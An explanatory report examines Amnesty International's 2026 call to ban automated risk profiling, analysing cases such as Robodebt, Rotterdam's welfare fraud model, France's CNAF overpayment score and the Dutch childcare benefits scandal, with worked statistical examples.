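# Amnesty International's 2026 call to ban AI risk profiling

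## What Amnesty asked for and what it means by risk profiling

Risk profiling means estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule when nobody has concrete grounds to suspect them. Benefit agencies use it to choose which claims to check for fraud, police forces to decide whom or where to watch, and immigration authorities to decide which visa applications need a closer look. Officials have always made such estimates, but many governments now leave them to software, which compares the data the state holds about a person with patterns in past cases or with fixed rules.

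In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report published in June, Amnesty International asks all states to ban automated risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. Amnesty calls these fields "high-stakes contexts" because decisions there can deprive people of their liberty, their income or their right to stay in a country. In a news release of 10 June, Amnesty International USA's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders* (2026), the organisation described the report as the first comprehensive assessment of risk profiling against international human rights standards.

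### The wording of the ban

The proposed ban covers "data-driven or rule-based predictive, profiling and risk assessment systems", whether or not a human makes the final decision. Data-driven systems apply patterns learned from past cases, while rule-based systems apply fixed rules, often written by officials. Because the ban covers both, an agency could not avoid it by replacing a trained model with a checklist that picks out the same people. The clause on human decisions removes a common government defence, that the software only suggests whom to check.

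In law enforcement, the ban would cover any system that police or criminal justice authorities use to assess the likelihood of offending or reoffending, including systems that make predictions about places. In migration, it would cover predictions that someone will break the law, threaten security or overstay a visa, along with systems that states use to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". In social security, it would cover screening claimants for future fraud and detecting past fraud from personal characteristics or data on social behaviour. It would also cover using such systems to determine eligibility, which could have wide consequences.

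Amnesty wants states to ban the development, production, sale and use of these systems. It also wants authorities to stop using them now, "regardless of changes to regulation". Investigators would then open a fraud case only if they had concrete evidence about the individual. Outside the three fields, for instance in the financial sector, Amnesty asks for safeguards such as independent impact assessments and public registers.

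Amnesty's legal conclusion is as sweeping as its remedy. It holds that risk profiling in the three fields "is incompatible with" international human rights law, which rules out even a well-designed and closely supervised system. A claim that such systems may violate human rights would not go that far. The summary line of Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* slightly blurs this difference by saying that the systems "may lead to misleading results that violate international human rights law", although the article itself uses Amnesty's stronger word.

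### What counts as a risk profile

Amnesty defines risk profiling as an assessment, evaluation or calculation of "the likelihood that individuals or groups will violate a law or rule". Unlike ordinary investigation, it is done without individual suspicion. The authority acts because a person resembles past offenders, before it has seen that person do anything wrong.

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 200 are cheating. The base rate, the share of the population in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 2 per cent. Software gives each claimant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agency investigates everyone who scores above 0.8. Suppose 500 people do, and 100 of them are cheating. The other 400 are false positives, people selected as risky who are not cheating. The system's precision, the share of selected people for whom the prediction is right, is 20 per cent. A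 random draw of 500 claimants would have included about ten cheats, so the software finds ten times as many as chance would, but four out of five people it selects are innocent. Much of the dispute over risk profiling is about which of these two facts should count, and Amnesty rejects the comparison with random selection as a measure of whether a system is effective.

In practice nobody knows who the 200 cheats are, although the example assumes that somebody does. The agency trains the software to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, which may show only that a past claim contained an error. The error is then a proxy for fraud, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Inputs can also be proxies. Where different ethnic groups live in different districts, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity even if ethnicity isn't in the data.

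Amnesty's definition excludes descriptions of suspects, because they concern a particular person and a particular crime. It also excludes factual mismatches between two records. For example, if an employer reports one wage and the employee declares another, a tax office may correct the return or ask for documents. Amnesty adds that even rules that check for such mismatches can discriminate indirectly if they flag marginalised groups more often, and that the state must bear the burden of proving abuse or fraud.

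Amnesty's definition of risk profiling is phrased in the future tense, but Amnesty also applies it to detecting fraud that has already happened, because in both cases officials group people, estimate the group's risk and assign that risk to the individual. To detect credit card fraud, a bank compares a payment with the cardholder's own habits, so a sudden purchase abroad suggests a stolen card. A benefits agency looking for "anomalies" instead compares a household with a norm for the whole population, and a household can depart from that norm simply because three generations live together.

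The boundary of risk profiling is less clear in mixed cases than in simple ones. An agency can combine a factual mismatch with age, address and family size in a single score, and Amnesty's chapter on definitions has no rule for such combinations.

### Robodebt, the Child Alert System and SISBEN

Amnesty gathered case studies from nine countries and says it chose them because their aims and methods "closely match the definition", but three of them do not match it closely.

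Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian programme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual wages from tax office records, averaged them over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred under-reporting and asked the person to disprove it. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

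Averaging gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 during 13 fortnights of full-time work, then study for the other 13, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the department finds A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, when the student earned nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the method suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

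Before Robodebt, officials also used averaging, but compliance officers examined the file and could demand information from the employer. Under Robodebt, according to a passage of the inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the recipient had to contradict the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a royal commission, estimated that the programme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

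The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, the royal commission found that income averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's method for calculating income, that the results were frequently wrong, and that the demands caused recipients and their dependants suffering. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Cabinet's budget committee had approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor official advice that it was unlawful. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while the cabinet submission was being prepared,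 and the other had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme.

Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty International report finds automated risk-profiling systems breach human rights* prominently presents Robodebt as the Australian example and puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 400,000. But Robodebt is a poor example of risk profiling. The department didn't estimate anyone's likelihood of breaking a rule, and it compared claimants with their own tax records, not with past offenders. On its face, this is the income mismatch that the definition excludes.

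Robodebt partly resembles risk profiling. The mismatch came from averaging income, not from anything the department had observed about the person, and the programme was automatic and rule-based. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the royal commission described business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". But Robodebt relied on a false assumption about when people earn their wages rather than a prediction about who would cheat. It is strong evidence of what automated enforcement can do once the state moves the burden of proof onto claimants. A ban on risk profiling might well have left it running, since its designers could have called it data matching. The royal commission proposed a different remedy in its 57 recommendations, which included asking the government to consider a common legal framework for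 automation in government services, with published business rules and a clear path to review, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Unlike Robodebt, Chile's Child Alert System uses prediction and scoring. It was built for the Ministry of Social Development and Family to estimate the risk that a child's rights will be violated. Municipal offices for children use each child's "risk index" to decide which cases to handle first. Drawing on 2022 research by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Amnesty argues that families who never asked for help may find being contacted highly invasive, that the ministry had published little about the model's design and performance, and that the make-up of the scored population created a risk of discrimination against poorer families.

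The system predicts which children may be victims, so it fits poorly with a definition that concerns people who may break a rule. A family visited because of a high score could reasonably feel under suspicion, since violations of a child's rights usually have a perpetrator, often a parent. But child protection is not one of the three fields in the ban, and the stated purpose of the score is to offer help sooner. The case better supports a worry about scoring families in secret than a claim about predicting offenders.

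Colombia's SISBEN, the Identification System of Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes, has two uses, which fit the definition of risk profiling differently. Its main use is to rate the population by prosperity so that the government can find people living in poverty. Cut-off points on the score determine who may apply for a particular payment. This ranks people by need and does not estimate wrongdoing. The fourth version, launched in 2021, added data exchange between public and private databases, and the government began to search the data for inconsistencies and penalise people who had allegedly lied. Amnesty reports that this work includes risk profiles, which fit the definition, but checks that only find that two records disagree may not.

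SISBEN also shows why the word "eligibility" in the ban matters. The recommendation's grammar allows two readings. The ban could forbid the poverty score itself, in which case Colombia would need another way to decide who qualifies for help, or it could forbid only the use of predictions about rule-breaking to decide eligibility. The definition of risk profiling supports the narrower reading, but the inclusion of SISBEN among the cases supports the broader one.

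### How Amnesty reached its position

The 2026 report follows more than a decade of investigations into particular practices. The earliest, in 2013, did not involve an algorithm. Amnesty's Dutch section studied police stops and searches in the Netherlands and concluded that ethnic profiling went beyond isolated incidents. In 2018 Amnesty's British section criticised the Gangs Matrix, a London police database that defined gang members vaguely and disproportionately affected Black boys and young men. Amnesty investigated predictive policing in the Dutch city of Roermond in 2020 and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model used non-Dutch nationality as a criterion, in 2021.

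Amnesty then examined welfare fraud detection in Denmark, and in October 2024 it joined a complaint to France's highest administrative court against the family benefits agency's scoring system. It also supported an investigation by journalists of a Swedish welfare system that disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. Sweden suspended that system in November 2025, Computer Weekly reported. In 2025 Amnesty also found that almost three-quarters of British police forces were using data-based tools to try to predict crime.

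In several of these cases, critics could identify a specific fault, such as a nationality criterion or a loose definition of "gang", and demand that the authority remove it. *Automating Suspicion* goes further and claims that removing such faults does not help because discrimination is inherent in the method.

To support such a broad claim, Amnesty turned to the academic literature. Its researchers surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026, in more than a dozen disciplines, and consulted nine academic experts in fields such as computer science, statistics and the philosophy of science. Seven experts, some of whom Amnesty had already consulted, reviewed the final text. The researchers also read court judgments and reports by United Nations bodies and by other campaign groups. They did not investigate individual cases of affected people for this report, relying instead on the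 earlier studies for those.

In this literature, Amnesty finds an "increasing interdisciplinary consensus" that complex social behaviour is extremely difficult or impossible to predict. It says it sought out more favourable publications and spoke to academics with more favourable views, which is to its credit. But its method chapter gives no search terms and no rules for including or excluding publications, so a reader cannot tell how well the 133 publications represent the field. The country cases come from a chapter about harmful state practices. They can show what goes wrong but not how often, because systems that cause no scandal are seldom investigated.

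### The argument from data to ban

According to Amnesty, governments have no reliable record of who committed crimes or fraud, so they train models on re-arrests or involuntary mistakes in benefit claims instead. The data usually come from files that agencies kept for other purposes. Amnesty argues that models trained on these records predict badly, and that the complexity of human behaviour would limit them even if the records were better. Developers also tend to rely on correlations without explaining why they hold or testing whether they are spurious. Amnesty calls the result pseudoscience, meaning an activity that resembles science but rests on fallacious assumptions.

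Past data reflect past inequality, so people from marginalised groups tend to receive higher scores and bear more of the errors. In Amnesty's view, deleting race or postcode does not fix this, because spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments can together reveal the same information. Extra checks on a group then uncover more violations there, and the new records can raise its scores again, creating a feedback loop.

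Amnesty also rejects the usual fixes. It considers statistical fairness measures inadequate, and it objects that human review comes too late, after the authority has already singled a person out. The law requires a state that treats people differently on a ground such as race to have an objective and reasonable justification. Amnesty concludes that doubtful benefits cannot justify grave harms, and it therefore calls for a ban.

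An accurate system would address only part of Amnesty's case, because Amnesty maintains that good predictions need not reduce fraud or crime, and that statistics about a group cannot justify treating one of its members as a suspect. Accuracy would still matter to the legal conclusion, which weighs a system's benefits against the harm it does. The case for a ban depends most on Amnesty's rejection of attempts to fix these systems. Evidence that many systems have discriminated can justify suspicion of the next one, and perhaps a rule that an agency must prove its system fair before using it. But to justify forbidding every system in three fields of government, Amnesty has to show that no choice of data, design or supervision would be good enough.

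## How a risk score is built and used

Before an agency uses a risk score to select people, someone has to decide whose past cases to use as training data, which outcome to predict, which facts about a person to include, and how many people to investigate. Agencies rarely let outsiders see these decisions, but Rotterdam did when it gave journalists its welfare fraud model.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

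About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to choose some of them for investigation. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the source code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of it instead, but it accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the same file.

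The model used 315 inputs for each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and days spent in financial difficulty. Dozens of inputs recorded appointments and other contact with the welfare office. Some recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a claimant's appearance. About 20 concerned language, including whether the person had met the Dutch language requirement for benefit recipients. Another input stored the person's language as one of 265 codes. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what that code meant.

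The training data came from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The city had selected some of them at random, and others because of anonymous tips or because it was investigating a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had a record of some irregularity, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of claimants. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

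Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine, a model that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions. One tree might first separate people under 35 from everyone else, then divide the younger group by whether they had met the language requirement and the older group by how long they had lived at their address. After at most nine questions, each person reaches an end point with a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, added one at a time during training, each correcting errors that the earlier trees left. The software adds up a person's 500 numbers and rescales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

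Because later questions depend on earlier answers, no input has a fixed weight. For example, being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 among people with children and by 0.022 among people without.

The city then ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10 per cent as high-risk. It usually investigated between 1,000 and 1,500 people a year. A ranking always has a top 10 per cent, so the city could have made as many referrals in a year with little fraud as in a year with a lot. It also selected people through random samples and themed investigations, and fed the results of all three methods back into the training data.

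Some of the people selected only had to show documents such as bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of people with high scores from 2018 onwards, and hundreds lost their benefits entirely. The city said it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, before they had been overpaid or underpaid for a long time. External auditors found in 2021 that claimants could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

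### What the city and Lighthouse found

In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found that the model was 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If this means the model raised the 21 per cent hit rate by half, about 32 of every 100 people selected would have had some irregularity.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". She based this on the model's ROC curve, which shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the real cases the model catches and what share of everyone else it wrongly selects. Random selection produces a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly above it. The city's figure conflicts with Mitchell's assessment less than it seems to, because if the city investigates the 10 per cent of people with the highest scores and 32 per cent of them have an irregularity,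 it catches about 15 per cent of all irregular cases, along with about 9 per cent of the people who have done nothing wrong.

Braun and colleagues tested which characteristics pushed people into the high-risk group. They first compared real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. Then, in copies of the data, they changed one characteristic for everybody and left the rest alone. Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When everyone was given one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

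Changing only gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to cross the threshold. Having poor rather than good Dutch made people 2.22 times as likely to cross it. But Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, so the model did not penalise every minority language. Combinations of traits had the largest effects. When everyone in a copy of the data was a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent crossed the threshold, over five times as many as when everyone was a single Dutch man.

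The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. Some of their altered copies of records may also describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a very young child. The copies are still good evidence of how the model used gender and language, because nothing else differed between them.

Rotterdam largely accepted the findings. Its code already contained a test for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed it had not used it. The city changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and said its own assessments had found bias it could not eliminate. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have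 low literacy.

### A score worked out by hand

Logistic regression is a simpler method that needs only a few lines of arithmetic, whereas 500 decision trees would be hard to work through by hand. Each input has a fixed weight. The agency takes a starting value, adds the weights that apply to a person, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agency wants to estimate the risk that it has overpaid a household. It uses four yes-or-no inputs, each of which counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't:

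z = −2.2 + 0.7 × (income varies) + 0.4 × (adult child at home) + 0.6 × (self-employed) − 1.2 × (a guardian manages the claim)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A household to which none of these applies has a z of −2.2 and a score of 0.10. A woman whose income varies and whose adult son lives with her has a z of −2.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = −1.1 and a score of 0.25. If the agency's threshold is 0.30, it does not select her for a check. She then starts some freelance work and reports it, as the rules require. Her z rises to −0.5 and her score to 0.38, so the agency selects her. She has made no mistake, but her score rose because self-employed people in the training data had more overpayments. The agency knows about her freelance work only because she reported it.

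Statisticians often express these weights as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a score of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. A weight of 0.6 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.6, or about 1.8, so freelance work multiplies the woman's odds by about 1.8. Her risk rose less, from 0.25 to 0.38, or by about half.

### France's overpayment score

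France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has used risk scores since 2010 and calculates them with logistic regression. Its local offices pay family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households a month, and CNAF scores each household monthly. Outsiders first learned the details from older versions of the code. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, gained access to some in 2023, and the newspaper Le Monde obtained the code for three models, as Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes.

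On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model, which its offices began using that month. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF says that it is looking for errors in what people declare and that most of its checks are not searches for fraud. In 2024, CNAF classified as fraud 7 per cent of the cases it checked because of a score.

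CNAF trained its model on 12,000 households that it had selected at random and then checked, which was an important advantage over Rotterdam's training data. Of these households, 18 per cent had a large, long-lasting overpayment. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years, so new checks do not change its weights in the meantime.

The new system consists of two models because France has changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025, the state has used data from employers and social insurance bodies to fill in most of the quarterly declaration for the RSA (a minimum income) and the *prime d'activité* (a supplement for people on low wages). CNAF reported that, a year after the change, claimants were approving 96 per cent of declarations without asking for a correction. Checks look back two years, so until March 2027 CNAF combines a score for the months before the change with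 a score for the months after it. The model for the earlier months has 17 variables, and the one for the later months has 11. The table gives some of the odds ratios, each relative to a comparison group such as households without a child over 19.

| Circumstance | Before pre-filled declarations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Partner not working | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
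| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| RSA above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Self-employment in the past two years | not used | 1.8 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Professional guardian manages the claim | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repeated unverified downward corrections of pre-filled income | not used | 2.9 |

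Because odds ratios multiply, in the model for the later months a household with a child over 19, total benefits above €1,400 and a *prime d'activité* above €250 has about 16 times the odds (2.1 × 2.9 × 2.6) of an otherwise similar household in the comparison group for all three. CNAF (2025) says in the minutes of an October meeting of its ethics committee that repeated downward corrections multiply the risk by 2.9, but this confuses odds with risk. For a household that starts at the average risk of 18 per cent, an odds ratio of 2.9 raises the risk to about 39 per cent, a little more than double.

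CNAF gives a reason for each weight, usually based on the benefit rules. For example, a child who earns more than 55 per cent of the minimum wage no longer counts as a dependant, and parents of older children may forget to report a child's job. Other weights depend partly on which outcome the score predicts. An overpayment is more likely to reach €600 when the household receives a lot of money, so predicting overpayments of that size directs attention to people who depend heavily on benefits, even if they make no more mistakes than others.

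The model is also designed to find only overpayments, although underpayments make up a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct. CNAF defends this choice by pointing out that 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments.

CNAF left out gender, address, nationality, earlier checks and data on how people contact the agency. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It excluded nationality even though the rules for foreign nationals differ and can lead to overpayments, so it seems to have accepted some loss of accuracy. Disability benefits passed CNAF's legal test but were left out because they did not improve the predictions enough. CNAF's account is not entirely consistent, because it says it removed all variables corresponding to grounds of discrimination at the outset,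 except for economic situation, but also says it kept some variables based on age.

Amnesty International's June report lists living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent and working while disabled among the criteria that raise a French risk score, but the new model uses none of these as variables.

Inspectors receive a list of households ranked from highest to lowest score. They can depart from it, for instance because they have other information or want to plan an efficient round of visits. In 2024 the scores led to 166,000 checks. CNAF presents this as less than 1 per cent of its total, 92 per cent of which consists of automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. The scores led to 46 per cent of the roughly 91,000 checks that sworn inspectors carried out on site, which are the most intrusive kind.

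### The case before the Council of State

The complaint that Amnesty joined in October 2024 came from fifteen organisations, led by La Quadrature du Net, and went to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The organisations had asked CNAF to abandon the algorithm and received no answer, which counts as a refusal. They want the court to annul that refusal, according to the English text of their claim, Amnesty International's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024). Ten more organisations joined later. In October 2025, France's public ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion that confirmed the discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

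One dispute is whether calculating a score is itself a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score could itself be such a decision. CNAF says that its score is not a decision and that inspectors do not have direct access to it. In response, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' latest brief, cites minutes from CNAF's ethics committee. According to these minutes, inspectors check almost all households in the top 1 per cent of scores and far fewer of those lower down.

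This is strong evidence for the claimants, at least for the highest scores. One per cent of 13.8 million households is 138,000, so checking nearly all of them could account for most of the 166,000 checks. At a meeting in November, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee had already noted "a real risk" that a court would treat the process as an automated decision if the score was decisive, according to the published minutes (CNAF, 2025).

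The two sides also disagree about an internal study from 2025. CNAF had earlier confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In the 2025 study, CNAF's statistics department compared the households with the highest 5 per cent of scores with all benefit claimants in 2024, using both the old and new models. According to the claimants, households receiving the RSA, the *prime d'activité*, housing benefit and several family benefits were overrepresented in the top group under both models. These family benefits included the allowance for disabled children, even though the new model has no variable for disability.

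The claimants submitted CNAF's study to the court in December 2025, and CNAF then argued that the study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net responds that it covered every benefit claimant, so it has no sampling error. The group adds that in 2021 CNAF checked about 1.9 per cent of households because of their scores, and that a pattern in the top 5 per cent is very unlikely to disappear among those households. That is probably right, although inspectors' choices could weaken or strengthen the pattern. CNAF plans to measure who is over-represented in actual checks and to compare the model's results with random selection, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

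French law allows differences in treatment that have a legitimate aim and use necessary and appropriate means, so over-representation alone does not decide the case. CNAF argues that paying people the correct amount is a legitimate aim and that it needs to target checks because it has limited staff. It concedes that the model selects poorer households more often than richer ones, but says this is unavoidable when most benefits depend on income. It adds that the model selects households with no income less often than random checks would, because these households have less to declare and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

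The claimants regard this as an admission, since French law also forbids discrimination against people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation. CNAF also defends its variables as information it needs anyway to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using a characteristic to calculate someone's benefits is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. Their argument is stronger, because a fund has to know how many children a family has before it can pay child benefit, but that doesn't by itself justify investigating the family more often.

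The new model has complicated the case because the claimants want the court to annul a refusal that concerned the old one. In January 2026 they asked for the old model's code, and they had received no answer when they filed their February brief. As a fallback, they therefore ask the court to rule that the new model has made the refusal unlawful. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. Amnesty's report, published that June, mentions no judgment.

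### Denmark's search for unusual households

Rotterdam and CNAF trained their models on the results of past checks. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, also looks for unusual households and for people with ties to other countries. It pays pensions, child allowances, housing benefits and several other benefits. According to Amnesty International, its Joint Data Unit combines data on millions of residents from public registers, including their citizenship, place of birth, changes of address, family relationships, housing, income, health and education. The authority uses risk-profiling models to analyse this data and flag people for investigation.

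Anomaly detection looks for unusual cases by measuring how far each household is from a norm, so it needs no record of who committed fraud. Suppose an authority looks at the number of adults at an address and the number of times the household has moved in five years. The average household has two adults, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.5, and has moved once, with a standard deviation of 1. A family with two parents and two grandparents that has moved four times is four standard deviations from the average on the first measure and three on the second. The combined distance is the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5. If the authority investigates every household with a distance above 3, it would investigate this family.

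A couple who live together might claim benefits as two single people and keep separate registered addresses. Each address has one adult, which is two standard deviations below the average, and each person has moved once, which is average. Each household's distance is 2, so the authority does not select them. In this example the method selects an honest family and misses the fraud, because it measures how rare a household is and does not test whether rarity is connected with cheating.

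An authority can try to establish that connection by checking whether unusual households have more incorrect claims, or by choosing measures that relate to the rules. Some ties to other countries could be relevant, since a long stay abroad may affect entitlement to a benefit that requires living in Denmark. Place of birth and citizenship are much weaker evidence because neither shows where a person lives now. Amnesty's 2026 summary lists both among the data that the Danish authority combines, but it gives no weights, so it does not show how much either raises a person's risk of investigation.

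## What the data record in place of fraud and crime

Because no agency has a complete record of fraud or crime, developers train risk models on labels such as re-arrests and mistakes in benefit claims. Amnesty International argues that risk profiling has little or no scientific validity because these labels differ from actual wrongdoing.

### Re-arrests and mistakes in claims

An arrest depends both on what a person did and on whether the police noticed and acted. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues point out in *A Validity Perspective* (2022), a paper on when the use of decision-making algorithms is justified, that arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately may therefore predict reoffending badly.

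Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in each of two districts, and 200 in each district commit another crime. The police catch half of them in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records contain 100 re-arrests in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first district twice as risky as people in the second. If policing does not change and the developer tests the model on the following year's arrests, the model will pass, because the new records contain the same distortion.

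Benefit fraud is harder to observe because it requires intent. A claimant who leaves wages off a form may have forgotten them or hidden them on purpose. Proving intent can take years and a court case, so agencies often record only the error. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which used any inaccuracy in a claim, deliberate or not, as its proxy for fraud. Independent investigations later found that the department's algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability.

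A measure has construct validity if it measures what its designer intended. A model can predict its label well and still lack construct validity. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people on a benefit, 2,000 have irregular pay. They have to report a new income every month, and 600 of them make a mistake, compared with 400 of the other 8,000. Fraud is equally common in both groups, at 1 per cent. A model trained on mistakes will pick out people with irregular pay. If the agency checks 1,000 of them, it will find about 300 mistakes, three times as many as in a random draw. But it will find only about ten cases of fraud, the same number as in a random draw.

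The problem largely disappears if the agency is looking for mistakes, as CNAF says it is. An inspector can usually work out whether a household received too much money without knowing why. Amnesty's criticism of labels is therefore much stronger against a score that officials treat as a sign of fraud than against one they treat as a sign of overpayment. This doesn't settle whether a likely overpayment justifies a home visit.

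Amnesty also argues more generally that the risk of crime or fraud cannot be observed or measured at all, because criminality is a human construct. This may be true of a criminal disposition, but a model does not have to measure one. Nobody can observe a 30 per cent chance of rain either, but forecasters test that figure by checking whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days for which they gave it. This works because people can see whether it rained. The main difficulty with crime and fraud is that nobody reliably records whether they occurred.

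Sometimes researchers can check a doubtful label against another source. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scored reports of child abuse by the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home. Removal depends partly on the authorities' own habits, but Coston and colleagues cite a study that found the score also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. Hospital records have gaps too, but child protection officials do not create those records, so the finding is reasonable evidence that the score captured some real danger.

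Coston proposes a test for another fault, in which a model predicts a characteristic such as race at least as well as the outcome it is supposed to predict. In a demonstration on American law students' data, a model used admission test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with those grades and 0.39 with being white. The test did not show that the model predicted success in law school better than race, even after the model was retrained with a method designed to remove information about race. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, since the sample may be too small, but also as a reason to reconsider the label or the whole task.

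### Why card fraud is easier to label

Banks have better fraud labels than benefit agencies. When a bank's software flags a card payment, the bank can ask the cardholder whether it was genuine, and often gets an answer within minutes. The cardholder also has a reason to report fraudulent payments that the software missed, so the bank learns about both kinds of error. When a benefit agency misses a fraud, there is usually no victim to notice it and complain.

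The labels for card fraud aren't perfect, because a cardholder can lie about a payment. Amnesty quotes a survey of fraud detection research that concluded nobody can be absolutely certain about the intention behind a transaction. It also quotes the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand, who described the output of fraud detection systems as a "suspicion score" that shows which cases deserve a closer look. This description fits a benefits score equally well, but a bank can resolve the suspicion quickly and cheaply, usually without treating its customer as the suspect.

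### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. It pays in advance, based on estimates of income and hours of care, and settles the amount later, so honest parents can easily be paid too much or too little. During the 2010s, concern about fraud led the government to make enforcement increasingly harsh and automated.

In 2013 the authority introduced a risk classification model. According to Amnesty, its developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. The more closely a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score, and the authority treated a high score as a warning of possible fraud.

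The model also considered whether the applicant was Dutch, so a parent without Dutch nationality was more likely to be investigated than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes the risk factor as dual nationality, but the regulator's explanation of the model concerned applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

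Amnesty concluded that the model discriminated directly on the basis of race. It also found that a self-learning component made the model focus on lower-income households, and that the combination of a low income and a high claim particularly affected single parents.

Removing nationality would have ended the most obvious discrimination, but the model would still have been trained on mistakes rather than fraud. A parent who reads Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on a Dutch form, so the model could give many immigrants higher scores based on other inputs, even if none of them had ever cheated. Officials would be wrong to read those scores as evidence of fraud, however accurately they predicted mistakes.

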